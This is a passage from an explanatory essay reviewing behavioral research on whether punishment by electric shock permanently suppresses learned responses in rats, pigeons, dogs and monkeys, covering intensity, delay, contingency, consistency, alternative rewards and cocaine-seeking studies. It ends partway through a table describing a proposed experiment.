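The first rat in the 0.5-milliampere group pressed 177 times in the eight sessions after the shock, almost exactly as often as the first unshocked rat. Its final total was still about 100 presses lower because it had fallen that far behind on the first day. This gap is evidence against Skinner's reflex reserve, since presses that the shock had merely held back should have appeared later, but it is not evidence that the rat had lost the habit.

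The three rats that received 1.0 milliampere responded differently. One pressed more in the next eight sessions than any unshocked rat, although it had also pressed the most before punishment. Another almost stopped, and when food returned it pressed only five times in three hours, even though its first press earned a pellet. The third did not press during the first hour with food available, but it pressed 422 times the next day and 831 times the day after. If Silva had stopped after that first hour, this rat's pressing would also have seemed eliminated.

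With only three rats in each group, the differences between group totals could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.14). Silva also pointed out that individual sensitivity must matter, since the same shock had such different effects. Boe and Church presented only group medians, so readers can't tell whether their rats varied as much.

Silva ran a second experiment with a punisher that Boe and Church had not used, a five-second blast of hot air from two hair dryers. All six punished rats recovered. In the second session they made a median of about 120 presses, compared with about 87 for the six unpunished rats, which is the sort of overshoot Estes had described. Their cumulative total still remained below that of the unpunished rats, by an average of 167 presses after the first session and 142 after the ninth. The effect might be called permanent because this shortfall lasted, but the rats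 had not lost the response.

Because of the same ambiguity, one set of data can support two different findings. In 2016, Mayer and Carvalho Neto repeated Skinner's slap experiment using hot air instead of a slap. The punished rats caught up with the unpunished rats in total presses, the measure Skinner used, but not in Boe and Church's percentages.

Better evidence for suppression after intense shock comes from Figueira's 2015 experiments, which Silva also describes. In the first, 20 rats went through a version of Skinner's procedure with a 1.0-milliampere shock in place of the slap. During the ten minutes of punishment, the shocked rats pressed an average of 5 times and the others 38 times. By the end of the experiment, the average totals were 54 and 257. Most of the gap therefore arose after the shock was turned off, when the punished rats made about 49 presses and the unpunished rats about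 219. Skinner was wrong to expect a stronger punisher to give the same result, at least over the few hours of testing he had used.

### Sudden and gradual introduction

The same shock can have different effects depending on how it is introduced. Neal Miller showed this in 1960 with rats that ran down an alley for food. All the rats had 150 training trials. During the last 75, Miller gave one group weak shocks and gradually made them stronger. After training, all the rats received a 335-volt shock (at most about 1.3 milliamperes) for a tenth of a second when they picked up the food. The rats that had received the gradually increasing shocks kept running much better than those introduced to the full shock suddenly.

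Brimer's (1961) master's thesis started from this result and a related one by Leon Kamin. Kamin had given rats a series of shocks of constant strength and found that later shocks disrupted their work for food less than that of rats with no experience of shock. So previous exposure to shock can be enough to reduce its effect, even without a gradual increase in strength.

Miller's rats did not benefit from earlier shocks given in a different apparatus, which is odd if the simplest explanation is right and animals just get used to shock. A 2018 review by Jean-Richard-Dit-Bressel and colleagues raises the possibility of counterconditioning, in which a shock that is regularly followed by a reward comes to signal the reward and becomes less aversive. Miller's rats received each weak shock just as they reached food, so they had many chances to learn that shock and food went together in that alley,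 which shocks elsewhere would not have taught them.

Counterconditioning may not be the whole explanation, because Baron and Antonitis found in 1961 that shocking mice in one apparatus made them less sensitive to punishment in another. However, their mice pressed the lever without having been trained to, so the two experiments differ in more than the change of apparatus.

Experience with stronger shocks can also make weaker ones suppress behavior more. When Hake and colleagues lowered the shock gradually, their monkeys responded less at a given intensity than they had at the same intensity on the way up. The researchers called this "behavioral inertia," meaning that behavior at a new intensity stays close to behavior at the previous one. They said this bias should be smaller after a large change in intensity than after a small one.

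If that is right, starting with a mild shock and increasing it only when the animal fails to stop is the order most likely to keep the animal responding. Something similar happened when experimenters gradually made shocks more frequent, from one per hundred presses to one for every press. None of the three rats showed lasting suppression, and overall their pressing increased.

This complicates the older results, because Azrin sometimes worked up from weak shocks to strong ones. Some of his pigeons may have kept pecking at voltages that would have stopped a bird new to shock. Church therefore thought that experiments with rising intensities understate the effect of intensity. A test of whether strong shock eliminates a habit should use strong shock from the start, on animals that have never been shocked.

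### Punishing an animal for eating

The most dramatic reports of lasting suppression come from punishing eating itself rather than a learned response that produces food. In 1950 Lichtenstein trained ten dogs to eat pellets while standing in a restraining frame, then gave each dog a two-second, 85-volt shock to the foreleg when it began to eat. The dogs stopped eating after an average of 1.7 shocks. On each of the next three days, they refused all 20 offers of food in the frame.

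In 1943, Masserman reported a more extreme effect in cats that received a blast of air or a shock as they ate. They mostly refused to eat in the apparatus for months, even though they were severely hungry and were not punished again. Solomon counted such cases as permanent suppression and wrote that the animals could starve themselves to death.

Three days is a short time in which to show that an effect is permanent. Some cats refused food in the apparatus for months, but they must have been eating elsewhere to survive, so they had not lost the response. Their refusal in the apparatus was complete and lasted longer than almost any suppression of lever pressing, but it was limited to that place. It is harder to judge whether a rat has lost its lever press only because the rat has no lever at home, where we could see whether it still presses.

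Punished eating does not always stay suppressed either. Braud and Prytula punished rats for licking a sugar solution by shocking their tongues or paws on no more than six trials. Other rats received shocks that did not depend on licking. Shock suppressed licking only temporarily in every group, and only the rats shocked on the paws for licking took longer to recover than unshocked rats.

The order of food and shock may explain part of the difference between these animals and Miller's. Lichtenstein's dogs and Masserman's cats had already started eating when they were punished, so food came to predict shock. According to Solomon, when shock instead signals that food is available, a trained cat may start eating within five seconds of the shock, with no sign of reduced appetite.

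### Could fear of the apparatus explain it?

Masserman's cats may simply have been afraid of the box where they had been hurt. The same could be true of a rat that no longer presses a lever. More intense shock would then suppress pressing for longer because it causes stronger fear, not because it weakens the habit.

Fear varies with shock intensity. Annau (1960), in *The Effects of the Intensity of the Unconditioned Stimulus*, measured the conditioned emotional response in rats at five shock levels up to 2.91 milliamperes. Rats given stronger shocks learned the fear faster and lost it more slowly, while the weakest shock did not disrupt behavior at all. A fear theory therefore predicts slower recovery after stronger shock, so slower recovery alone cannot show that punishment has weakened a response.

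Estes had compared punishment with shocks unrelated to pressing, but he had not matched the shocks. Figueira matched them in a second experiment, with 30 rats. One group received a 1.0-milliampere shock for every press during the first ten minutes without food. Each rat in a second group received a shock whenever its partner in the first group did, and a third group received none. At first, both shocked groups pressed less than the unshocked group. Over five one-hour sessions, the rats with unrelated shocks came to press nearly as much as the unshocked rats, while the punished rats did not recover.

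This suggests that fear of the box accounts for the early suppression but not for its persistence. But the design has a flaw, which Church had described in 1963. In any pair, one rat is likely to be more sensitive to shock than the other. If the sensitive one is the partner, it stops pressing first, and the punished rat soon gives itself enough extra shocks to stop as well. If the sensitive one is the punished rat, it stops first, and its partner receives no more shocks and goes on pressing. Across many pairs, the punished rats will therefore seem more suppressed on average, even if it makes no difference what they were doing when the shock came.

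Lichtenstein's experiment with dogs avoided that problem, though on a very small scale. Three additional dogs received the shock when food appeared, before they began to eat. They were in the same frame and had the same reason to fear it, yet they did not stop eating. Fear of the place was evidently not enough to stop them after so few shocks.

Neither result rules out a more specific fear, of the lever or of eating, which could also suppress a response that is still intact. Comparing shocks that follow the response with shocks unrelated to it becomes less informative as the shocks get stronger. Church expected the two to differ most at low intensities, because at high intensities animals in both groups may hardly respond at all. General fear is therefore hardest to rule out after the shocks most likely to produce lasting suppression.

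## How much do delay and inconsistency matter?

In Figueira's second experiment, both rats in each pair received the same shocks at the same moments, but only one rat caused them by pressing. The paired rats therefore differed in *contingency*, which is whether the response causes the punishment. Contingency is easy to confuse with *delay*, the time between a response and the punishment it causes, and with *consistency*, the share of responses that bring punishment.

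In an invented example, four rats go through a series of separate trials. On each trial, a rat can press a lever once or leave it alone.

| Rat | Chance of shock after a press | Chance of shock without a press | Difference | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 0% | 100 points | None |
| B | 100% | 0% | 100 points | 20 seconds |
| C | 25% | 0% | 25 points | None |
| D | 25% | 25% | 0 points | – |

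The difference between the two chances is a simple measure of contingency. For Rats A, B and C, it equals the share of presses punished because shocks never come without a press, which is one reason people confuse contingency with consistency. Rat D, like Rat C, receives a shock after one press in four, but it is equally likely to receive one when it doesn't press, so it gains nothing by stopping.

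The usual advice is to punish immediately and consistently. Most of the evidence comes from sessions in which responses were still being punished with shock, so it is about suppression during punishment rather than after it ends.

### Delay

In 1924 John B. Watson, the founder of behaviorism, ridiculed the idea that a beating in the evening could stop a child from repeating what the child had done that morning. Estes's theory of fear conflicted with Watson's view, because a shock can frighten an animal no matter what it has just done.

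In 1956, Azrin compared two ways of timing shocks in pigeons that pecked a key for food on a three-minute variable-interval schedule. The light on the key alternated between blue and orange every two minutes, and the birds received shocks only during orange. The shocks were strong, up to 5 milliamperes, and lasted half a second. In one arrangement, the shock followed the first peck after a certain time had passed. In the other, it came as soon as the time was up, whether or not the bird had pecked.

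Church reports that the birds pecked far less when the shock depended on a peck than when it came regardless of pecking. Keller (1974), in *Some effects of fixed interval shock on behavior*, adds that the two arrangements suppressed pecking equally at first, but pecking then recovered only when the shocks came regardless. This happened while the shocks continued, so the experiment does not show which birds would have recovered sooner once Azrin turned the shocks off.

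Azrin called the two arrangements immediate and non-immediate punishment, and Solomon cited the experiment as evidence about delay. But the non-immediate shocks would have come whether or not the bird pecked, so they were not delayed consequences of a peck. Church more accurately treated the experiment as a test of contingency.

The effect of delay is hard to isolate when an animal responds steadily, because a shock delayed after one response may closely follow another. A rat that presses 40 times a minute presses every 1.5 seconds. If a press produces a shock 20 seconds later, the rat has pressed about 13 more times by then, and the shock arrives no more than 1.5 seconds after the latest press.

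In 1959 Kelleher and Cook avoided this overlap by delivering the delayed shock only if the animal did not respond again before it was due. Responding increased. Keller points out that an animal that responded quickly enough never received a shock, so the procedure resembled avoidance training, and negative reinforcement may have kept the animals responding.

Keller reports that Camp, Raymond and Church (1967) found that delayed shock suppressed rats' responding in much the same pattern as shock unrelated to responding. This finding again concerns responding during punishment. If the rats were pressing steadily, the delayed shocks would have come at more or less arbitrary points among the presses, so the similarity is not surprising.

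Kamin's 1959 experiment removed the overlap by using separate trials. Each rat in a two-compartment box received a 1.1-milliampere shock unless it crossed to the other side within ten seconds of a signal. Once a rat had avoided the shock 11 times in a row, Kamin shocked it for crossing instead, either immediately or after 10, 20, 30 or 40 seconds. The longer the delay, the more times the rats crossed before they stopped. Even the rats with a 40-second delay stopped crossing considerably sooner than rats that Kamin did not punish.

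Kamin's count measures how fast punishment took effect, not how long the effect lasted, because crossing continued to bring shock until the rat stopped. His rats had also learned to cross to avoid shock. Solomon warned that punishing such a response with the same kind of shock often strengthens it at first, so the exact numbers may not apply to a response learned for food.

Cohen (1968), in *Punishment: The Interactive Effects of Delay and Intensity of Shock*, measured how much stronger a shock has to be to make up for a delay. Rats pressed a lever for food on separate trials, and the shock followed after 0, 7, 14 or 28 seconds. An immediate shock of about 0.20 milliamperes was enough to reduce pressing substantially, but delayed shocks had to be about 0.50 milliamperes or more. As the shock grew stronger, pressing declined gradually in some rats and abruptly in others.

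Cohen related the higher figure to an experiment on conditioned fear by Annau and Kamin. They found that a signal for unavoidable shock made rats work more slowly for food only if the shock was at least 0.49 milliamperes. Church notes that their 0.28-milliampere shock, though too weak to do this, was strong enough to punish a response. So a weak shock may suppress pressing only if it comes soon enough for the rat to connect it with the press. After a delay, the shock may have to be strong enough to make the rat afraid of its surroundings.

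A delay can also change the order of food and shock. In the usual experiment, the shock comes just before the food, which allows the counterconditioning that Jean-Richard-Dit-Bressel and colleagues describe. If the shock comes 20 seconds later, the rat has probably already eaten. This change in order should make delayed shock more effective, so it cannot explain why delay weakens punishment.

In 1945, Mowrer and Ullman varied the delay of shock but always delivered it after the rat had taken the food. They first taught rats to run to a food cup and eat when a three-second buzzer sounded. They then began shocking any rat that ate before the buzzer ended, while a rat that waited could eat safely. The shock came 3, 6 or 12 seconds after the buzzer started. The later it came, the less often the rats waited. This effect, too, was measured while punishment was in force.

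Not every experiment has found that delay matters. Church lists two with Y-shaped mazes, one from 1931 that found punishment had a weaker effect after longer delays and one from 1955 that did not. More recent evidence suggests that delay does matter. *Delay of punishment highlights differential vulnerability to developing addiction-like behavior* (2024) measured how strong a shock rats would accept to earn sweet food. A three-second delay made no significant difference. With a six-second delay, the rats made about 48 responses, compared with 22 when the shock was immediate. With a 12-second delay, they accepted a shock about eight times as strong, measured by electric charge.

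The same rats averaged about 122 responses per baseline session both before the first shock and at the end of the experiment, so on average the shocks caused no lasting suppression. The comparison cannot show whether the effects of immediate shocks wear off more slowly than those of delayed shocks, because the researchers tested the delays on the same rats.

Delay may weaken punishment because animals fail to connect a late shock with what they did, but it can also weaken punishment in animals that seem to expect the shock. In *Sex Differences and Effects of Predictive Cues on Delayed Punishment Discounting* (2019), rats could choose between a safe lever and one that brought a larger reward and a shock. They chose the larger reward more often when the shock was delayed longer. Yet they moved around less while waiting after choosing the punished lever than after choosing the safe one, which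 suggests that they expected the shock. They may have given a later shock less weight.

The most direct evidence about delay and persistence comes from dogs. In his 1963 address, Solomon described preliminary observations of puppies that were swatted with a newspaper for eating horsemeat but could eat pellets freely. When horsemeat was the only food available, the puppies would starve rather than eat it. In a 1968 follow-up experiment, Solomon, Turner and Lessac swatted dogs either immediately or some seconds after they began to eat the forbidden food. They later left the hungry dogs alone with that food. The dogs that had been swatted immediately went much longer without eating it than those swatted after the longest delay.

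No one punished the dogs during this test, so the difference was in how long suppression lasted. But the punished act was eating, which punishment sometimes suppresses unusually well, rather than a response the dogs had learned to make for food. The dogs had also learned that another food was safe. A dog that received a late swat had time to eat more of the meat first, so the groups may have differed in reward as well as delay.

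### Contingency

Church concluded that shock suppresses a response more when the response causes it, based largely on Azrin's work with pigeons and a 1955 experiment by Hunt and Brady. Hunt and Brady's rats pressed a lever for food on a one-minute variable-interval schedule, and a signal came on for three minutes during each 12-minute session. One group received a 1.5-milliampere shock for every press during the signal. The other group received two brief shocks of the same strength when the signal ended, whether or not they had pressed.

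Both groups almost stopped pressing the lever during the signal. The rats given unavoidable shocks crouched, froze and defecated, while the punished rats started to press and then broke off. In other sessions, with no signal or shock, the rats given unavoidable shocks still pressed less than the punished rats.

Hunt and Brady then measured persistence by running ten days of sessions without shock. Suppression lasted considerably longer in the rats that had received unavoidable shocks. In a 1965 experiment with pigeons, the effects of response-produced shock also faded faster than those of unavoidable shock. Shocks that an animal causes can therefore give it a stronger reason to stop responding without making the suppression last longer.

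Like Estes, Hunt and Brady did not match the number of shocks between groups. The rats that could not prevent shocks may have received more of them, which could explain why their fear lasted longer.

Brown and Kent (1965), in *Sequential Effects of Contingent and Non-Contingent Punishment*, paired rats so that both received the same shocks, as Figueira later did. As noted earlier, weak shocks for every press suppressed pressing for nineteen one-hour sessions. The partners, whose shocks did not depend on their own presses, slowed down much less and partly recovered during those sessions. The shocks continued throughout, as they did for Azrin's pigeons. The design also has the flaw Church identified in all such pairings, which biases the results toward greater suppression in the rats that control the shocks.

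Logan avoided pairing by making shock depend on how fast a rat ran. Rats ran down a four-foot alley and could be shocked as they crossed the last foot. Rats shocked for running fast slowed down, but rats shocked for running slowly did not speed up. If fear of the alley were the only influence, both groups should have slowed. The result suggests the rats learned something about their own speed, although fear may have kept the second group from running faster.

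There is also evidence against Church's conclusion. In another pigeon experiment, one group of birds was shocked for pecking while a visual signal was on, and paired birds received the same shocks regardless of what they did. During the signal, the unrelated shocks suppressed pecking for food more than the shocks for pecking did. When a peck turned on the signal, the birds that had received unrelated shocks pecked less to avoid it, but the birds that had been shocked for pecking did not. Apparently, only the birds that had received unrelated shocks came to fear the signal.

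### Why stronger suppression need not last longer

The pigeon results suggest one explanation for Hunt and Brady's result. An animal that receives unavoidable shocks learns to fear whatever precedes them, while an animal shocked for pressing can learn that pressing is dangerous and not pressing is safe. While the shocks continue, the second animal has more reason to hold back, because holding back prevents them. When the first animal holds back, it loses food without avoiding any shocks, so it has reason to start pressing again even if it is still afraid.

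When the shocks stop, a rat that fears a signal can learn that the signal is now harmless by sitting through it, though it may need to do so many times. A punished rat has to press the lever to learn that pressing is now safe, so its suppression may be brief if it still presses now and then, and very long if it never does.

This would help reconcile Hunt and Brady's result with Figueira's, in which the punished rats stayed suppressed and their partners recovered. Hunt and Brady's punished rats kept approaching the lever and had long safe periods to press for food. Figueira's punished rats had no safe signal and no food to draw them back. No experiment changed only these conditions, so other differences, including the number of shocks, could also be responsible.

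By the same reasoning, the usual measure of effective punishment, how far responding falls while the punishment is in force, can mislead about how long the effect will last. A rat that stops after two shocks has had little experience of being punished. A rat that takes 50 shocks to stop looks more resistant, but it has learned far more about the danger and may be slower to unlearn it.

### Consistency

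Azrin, Holz and Hake studied the effect of consistency in 1963, using what they called fixed-ratio punishment. Pigeons pecked for food on a variable-interval schedule and received a shock after every *n*th peck. The smaller *n* was, the less the birds pecked. At first they tended to speed up between shocks, but eventually they settled at a steady, reduced rate. Occasional shocks suppressed pecking more slowly and less completely than a shock for every peck.

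When the shocks stopped, the birds pecked faster than before for a while, as Azrin's other pigeons had done after punishment of every peck. Neither arrangement had eliminated the habit. Other pigeons, shocked after every tenth peck, eventually returned to their original rate when experimenters brought the intensity back down. Consistency clearly affected how much these birds pecked during punishment, but their recovery gives no reason to think that consistent punishment suppresses pecking permanently.

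People also avoid a response more when punishment follows it more often. In an experiment from *A cognitive pathway to punishment insensitivity* (2023), 143 participants had a choice of actions, one of which could produce a cue associated with punishment. The chance of this was 10, 20 or 40 percent, depending on the participant's group, and those with a higher chance avoided the action more. As with the rats in the invented table that never received a shock without pressing, contingency and consistency rose together for these participants. This experiment, too, measured behavior while the penalty was in force.

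The most informative experiment on persistence is in *Effectiveness of fixed ratio punishment and durability of its effects* (Storms and Boroczi, 1966). Hooded rats pressed a bar for food and received a 0.6-milliampere shock after every press, every second press, every fourth or every eighth. The shocks lasted a quarter, half or full second. All the rats eventually stopped pressing. When the experimenters tested them again two weeks later, some did not resume, including several that had received the least frequent shocks.

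While punishment was in effect, short shocks suppressed pressing less when they followed only some presses than when they followed every press. One-second shocks suppressed it about equally well either way. A longer shock could evidently make up for lower consistency, much as a stronger shock made up for delay in Cohen's rats.

Storms and Boroczi's result shows that responding can still be suppressed two weeks later even if not every response was punished. It does not show that inconsistent punishment has a longer-lasting effect, because some of the other rats also failed to resume responding.

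There is a good reason to expect inconsistent punishment to wear off slowly. If every press has brought a shock, one safe press shows that something has changed. If one press in eight has brought a shock at random, a rat will make eight safe presses in a row about a third of the time even though nothing has changed. It would need 23 safe presses in a row before such a run became less than 5 percent likely:

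(7/8)²³ ≈ 0.046.

A rat does not do this calculation, and because Storms and Boroczi shocked exactly every eighth press, a rat able to count could have noticed the change sooner. But the general point holds for reward. Animals fed for only some of their responses usually keep responding longer after the food stops than animals fed for every response. This is the partial reinforcement extinction effect.

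Hilton (1967) looked for the same effect in fear and found that, after the shocks stopped, a signal suppressed rats' behavior for longer if it had preceded shock only some of the time than if it had always done so. The rats were learning about a signal rather than the consequences of a response, so the result supports the explanation of Storms and Boroczi's finding only indirectly.

### When occasional shocks keep a response going

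If shocks are rare and predictable, an animal can learn when it is safe to respond. Some of Azrin's 1956 pigeons could receive a shock only after a fixed time, and they came to peck quickly at first and then more slowly as the next shock approached. Punishment controlled when the birds pecked but left them plenty of time to do it, a pattern that their average rate doesn't show.

In 1968, Kelleher and Morse gave squirrel monkeys food on a two-minute variable-interval schedule and a shock for the first response after every ten minutes. After long exposure, the monkeys responded slowly just after a shock and faster as the next one became due. Animals usually show this pattern when food is due at the end of a fixed interval. When Kelleher and Morse stopped the food, the monkeys continued to respond. When they also stopped the shock, responding declined as it does in extinction.

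The shock seems to have become a reinforcer, but only when it was infrequent. Responding fell sharply when shocks came every three minutes instead of every ten. When two conditions alternated, the monkeys responded in the one where a shock was due after ten minutes and held back in the one where every response brought a shock.

Keller suggested several reasons why Azrin's pigeons and these monkeys might have behaved so differently, including species, the way the shock was delivered, and the presence of a warning light. Other researchers had reported that monkeys would work to produce shock, but they had usually trained the monkeys to respond to avoid it first. Because Kelleher and Morse's procedure included no such training, Keller thought the finding needed to be repeated. The finding is a poor model for most punishment, but it shows that a shock strong enough to suppress a response when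 it follows every time can help maintain that response when it follows rarely.

### Does immediate, consistent punishment last longer?

The limited evidence on persistence favors immediate punishment, and most of it comes from the dogs of Solomon, Turner and Lessac. Cohen's rats provide indirect support. They needed less than half as much current to slow their pressing when the shock was immediate, so with a shock of fixed strength, immediate punishment is more likely to stop a response completely. Keller's account of Azrin's pigeons is consistent with this, since pecking recovered under shocks that did not depend on a peck. Hake's monkeys recovered at once after punishment ended unless their suppression had been complete or prolonged. If complete suppression slows recovery, anything that makes it easier to achieve, such as immediacy, should help suppression last.

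The same argument applies to consistency, but with less experimental support. Consistent punishment usually works faster, and with a short or weak shock it may be the only kind that stops the response. But there was no sign in Storms and Boroczi's rats or Hilton's that consistency keeps the response from returning once it has stopped, and Hilton's result suggests the opposite.

Punishing every response until the animal stops, and then punishing only occasional responses, might combine the advantages of both. The animal would learn quickly and would later have trouble telling that punishment had ended. None of these experiments tried this order. The reverse order, in which shocks started rare and gradually became more frequent, left three rats pressing more than before.

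To test whether delay or consistency itself affects persistence, an experimenter would have to adjust the strength of the shock for each group until all the animals reached the same level of suppression, and then stop the shocks. Otherwise, an advantage for immediate punishment could just mean that it suppressed the response more to begin with. Storms and Boroczi came close to this, since all their rats had stopped responding before the two-week wait, but the rats had probably needed different numbers of presses and shocks to stop.

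## Does suppression last longer when reward stops or another route to it opens?

When Azrin's pigeons began pecking again despite the shocks, some of their pecks were still earning food, so their rate depended on both the food and the shocks. The recovery in pecking could mean that the shock had lost some of its effect, or only that the food was still counteracting it.

If the experimenter then turns off the shock but leaves the feeder on, pecking still produces food and is no longer punished, so it should return even if the punishment was highly effective. Rats also stop pressing a lever when the food stops, but this doesn't show that food is a weak reward.

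A variable-interval schedule makes the return especially easy. The timer keeps running while the rat stays away from the lever, so a pellet is probably waiting when it comes back. If the timer runs out at random, once a minute on average, the chance that a pellet is ready after *t* minutes is

1 − e^(−t),

or 63 percent after one minute and 95 percent after three. A rat that has avoided the lever for ten minutes will almost certainly earn food with its first press. If each press instead had a one-in-20 chance of producing food, the first press would pay off only 5 percent of the time, however long the rat had waited. Many of the experiments in which animals recovered used variable-interval schedules, which reward a hesitant return about as well as any schedule could.

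### When the response still earns food

Even fairly effective punishment can become slightly less effective while food is available. In *Instrumental aversion coding in the basolateral amygdala and its reversion by a benzodiazepine* (2021), rats could press two levers, available at different times, that each earned food about every half minute. Every tenth press on one lever also brought a 0.4-milliampere shock. The rats pressed that lever much less than the other, but after an initial drop, their pressing on it gradually increased again over the six sessions.

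In *Recovery of responses during mild punishment*, Rachlin (1966) alternated two conditions in which pigeons earned food by pecking, and punished pecks with mild shock in only one. The birds eventually pecked equally fast in both, so the shock seemed to have stopped working.

Rachlin then stopped the food. When the shocks continued, the birds stopped pecking sooner in the punished condition than in the unpunished one, so the shock could still reduce pecking once there was no food to offset it. If the shock had become a signal for food, as Solomon's weakest shocks could, the birds should have pecked longer. Another possibility is that the food had made the shock tolerable, and that the shock became unpleasant again without it. In either case, the birds' full recovery had depended on the food.

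When Rachlin stopped the shock along with the food, the result reversed, and the birds pecked longer in the condition where they had been shocked. The end of the shock may have partly made up for the loss of food.

In a second experiment, Rachlin punished pecking in neither condition, then in one, then in both, and finally only in the other. The birds recovered less with each cycle. If they had been getting used to shock, they should have recovered more. Rachlin concluded that, apart from passing emotional reactions, reward and punishment have symmetrical effects. On that view, a response should come back when punishment ends, just as it fades when reward ends. But the shocks were mild, so the experiment does not show whether the symmetry holds for shocks strong enough to stop a response completely.

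Food also matters more to a hungrier animal, and one of the rats that Storms, Boroczi and Broen had punished resumed the punished response when it was hungrier. Solomon described animals punished for touching an object that gave them food. They sometimes stayed near the object when slightly hungry, but when very hungry they stayed farther away and yet were more likely to end up touching it. An animal that keeps its distance has therefore not necessarily lost interest in the food. Hunt and Schlosberg had seen the same effect in 1950 in rats whose water supply was electrified.

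### When the food has stopped

Continued reward cannot explain every recovery. Estes's rats pressed more and more after the shocks ended, although pressing no longer earned anything.

The rats may still have expected food. Shahan and colleagues revisited the explanation that shock comes to signal that pressing will not produce food. If that is right, the rats could have taken the end of the shocks as a sign that pressing might produce food again. Holz and Azrin showed in 1961 that shock can also signal that responding will produce food. According to Solomon, animals used to receiving shock together with food may respond longer in extinction if their responses continue to bring shock.

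Suppression by stronger shocks has sometimes lasted until food returned. One of Silva's rats resumed pressing only on the second day with food, so neither the shock nor nine hours without food had eliminated the habit.

Stopping the reward should make suppression last longer, if only because an occasional press is no longer rewarded. But it also starts ordinary extinction, so an experimenter who both punishes pressing and stops the reward cannot attribute the absence of pressing to punishment alone.

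### A second route to the same food

In 1943, Whiting and Mowrer rewarded rats for taking one route to food and then punished them for taking it. Once the rats had stopped, the experimenters opened a new route that also led to food. Solomon reported that the rats never took the old route again.

Solomon concluded from this that if an animal learns a new way to get what it wants while the old way is suppressed, even a very weak punishment can have very long-lasting effects. Most of the experiments that had found only temporary suppression offered no alternative, and for many of their animals it was "a case of take a chance or go hungry." In those conditions, Solomon expected recovery to depend mainly on how hungry the animal was and how intense the punishment had been.

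This explains well why the animals stayed away, but like Warden and Aylesworth's rats, they may have kept the habit and had no reason to act on it. If the new route was just as convenient, it might have drawn them away from the first even without punishment. Testing that would take another group of rats that had the second route but were never punished for using the first.

In one of Solomon's examples, a dog punished for urinating indoors will reliably wait if it can go outside. The dog still urinates, but it has learned where to do it, and this very effective suppression may last for the rest of its life.

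In 1963, Holz, Azrin and Ayllon punished a response in mental hospital patients with a period in which the patients could not earn rewards. This reduced the response much more when the patients had another, unpunished way to earn the same reward. Joseph Pear, in a textbook on learning, gives the general rule that punishment works faster and more completely when another response earns the same reward at the same rate.

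Both findings are about responding while punishment is in force. *Disinhibition of ventral tegmental area during initial punishment learning* (2026) includes a brief test of rats without shock. The rats first had access to two levers at separate times. They could press either one for food, but every tenth press on one of them brought a shock. The experimenters then presented both levers together and turned off the shock. The rats strongly preferred the lever that had never brought a shock.

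The rats still preferred the unpunished lever after the shocks stopped, at least for one test. But this preference does not show how they would have behaved if the punished lever had been the only one. Without a better option, they might have gone straight back to pressing it.

An alternative source of reward could even help preserve the old habit, a possibility that Rawson, Leitenberg and colleagues discussed for extinction. When experimenters stop rewarding one response and generously reward another, animals switch so quickly that they have little experience of the old response going unrewarded. The old response may therefore never fully extinguish, and it can return if the new one is no longer rewarded. Psychologists call this return resurgence.

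The same reasoning applies to punishment. A rat with a new route to food seldom tries the old one. Avoiding the old route would prolong the suppression but also preserve whatever the rat had learned about it.

### Rats that work for cocaine

Addiction researchers have studied these questions with drugs as well as food, because addicted people often keep using a drug despite the harm. Pelloux, Murray and Everitt (2014), in *Differential vulnerability to the punishment of cocaine related behaviours*, observed that laboratory animals, unlike most drug users, usually have no alternative to the drug. Solomon made a similar complaint about food experiments fifty years earlier.

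Their rats pressed a "seeking" lever to gain access to a "taking" lever, which delivered cocaine when pressed once. Some rats could also get sugar water by poking their noses into an opening. In each of eight daily sessions, half of the cycles ended in a half-second, 0.5-milliampere shock and no cocaine. Because the punishment combined shock with the loss of cocaine, the experiment cannot show how much each contributed.

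In the first experiment, the rats had little experience with cocaine. Punishing the taking press reduced their cocaine use less than punishing the seeking press did when they had no sugar water, but the two worked equally well when they had it.

The second experiment used 105 rats that had been given access to cocaine for either one or six hours a day for about two weeks. This time the researchers punished only seeking. Without sugar water, punishment suppressed seeking less in the rats with six-hour access than in those with one-hour access. When sugar water was available, the two groups' averages did not differ.

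A minority of rats, not apparent from the averages, continued to make more than 100 seeking presses a session. These rats were more common after six-hour access, and sugar water did not make them less common, even though they worked for it about as much as the others did. The alternative reward helped suppress seeking only in rats that punishment could already influence. Rats that want cocaine may also not accept sugar water as a substitute, whereas Whiting and Mowrer's rats had found another way to the same reward.

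The way a rat earns its reward also affects how much punishment it will tolerate. Jones, Spencer and colleagues (2024), in *Random interval schedule of reinforcement influences punishment resistance for cocaine in rats*, trained 120 rats to work for cocaine and 55 to work for food on a similar pair of levers. For some rats, each seeking press had a one-in-20 chance of giving access to the taking lever. For the others, the first press started a timer of random length, averaging 60 seconds, and the first press after it ran out gave access. Over four days, the rats received a brief 0.4-milliampere shock after they completed seeking on a third of the trials, but they could still collect the reward.

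| Reward and sex | Result during punishment |
|---|---|
| Cocaine, males | Rats on the timer completed fewer trials than the others before punishment, but more during it |
| Cocaine, females | Rats on the timer completed fewer trials before punishment, and about as many during it |
| Food, males | Most rats on both schedules kept earning food at close to their earlier rate |
| Food, females | By the fourth day, rats on the timer had kept up their earnings better |

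The difference was clearest in the males that worked for cocaine. In the females, it was significant across the four days combined but not on the fourth day alone.

In the cocaine groups, punishment reduced seeking presses by a similar proportion on both schedules. Rats on the timer completed more trials because they could finish seeking with as few as two presses if they waited long enough between them, while rats on the other schedule needed an average of 20. A rat on the timer could therefore slow down a lot and still complete most of its trials. Since shocks depended on completed trials, it also kept receiving most of its shocks.

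Jones and colleagues did not think this arithmetic explained the rats' resistance. If it did, the rats that pressed fastest before punishment should have been the most resistant, because they had the most presses to spare. The researchers found no such relationship. They suspected that timed schedules encourage habits, meaning actions that an animal continues even when it no longer values the result. That is plausible, but the experiment compared schedules and did not test whether habits were the cause.

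Neither cocaine study tested how long suppression lasted after the shocks ended. But one reason Jones and colleagues gave for excluding rats from an earlier study was that the rats' cocaine use had not returned to its pre-punishment level. Some rats may therefore have stayed suppressed even after a brief, mild shock on only a third of trials, with the drug still available.

### Comparing punishment fairly with extinction

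In 1963, Holz and Azrin compared several ways to stop pigeons from pecking a key for food. Changing the stimuli around the birds reduced pecking at once, but the effect soon wore off. Feeding the birds until they were full also worked quickly, but the effect could last only while they stayed full. Extinction took longer. Intense shock worked immediately and could stop pecking completely. Punishment therefore did very well on speed and completeness, but these results don't establish that its effect is permanent.

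It is hard to compare how long the effects of punishment and extinction last, because experimenters usually end the two procedures differently. After punishment, they often turn off the shock and leave the feeder on, but after extinction they leave the feeder off. Only the punished animal can then earn food by responding, so punishment will look more temporary even if the habit is equally strong in both animals.

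A fairer experiment would start with four groups of rats that had all learned to press for food.

| Treatment | What a rat can learn about pressing |
|---|---|
| Food continues, no shock | It still pays |
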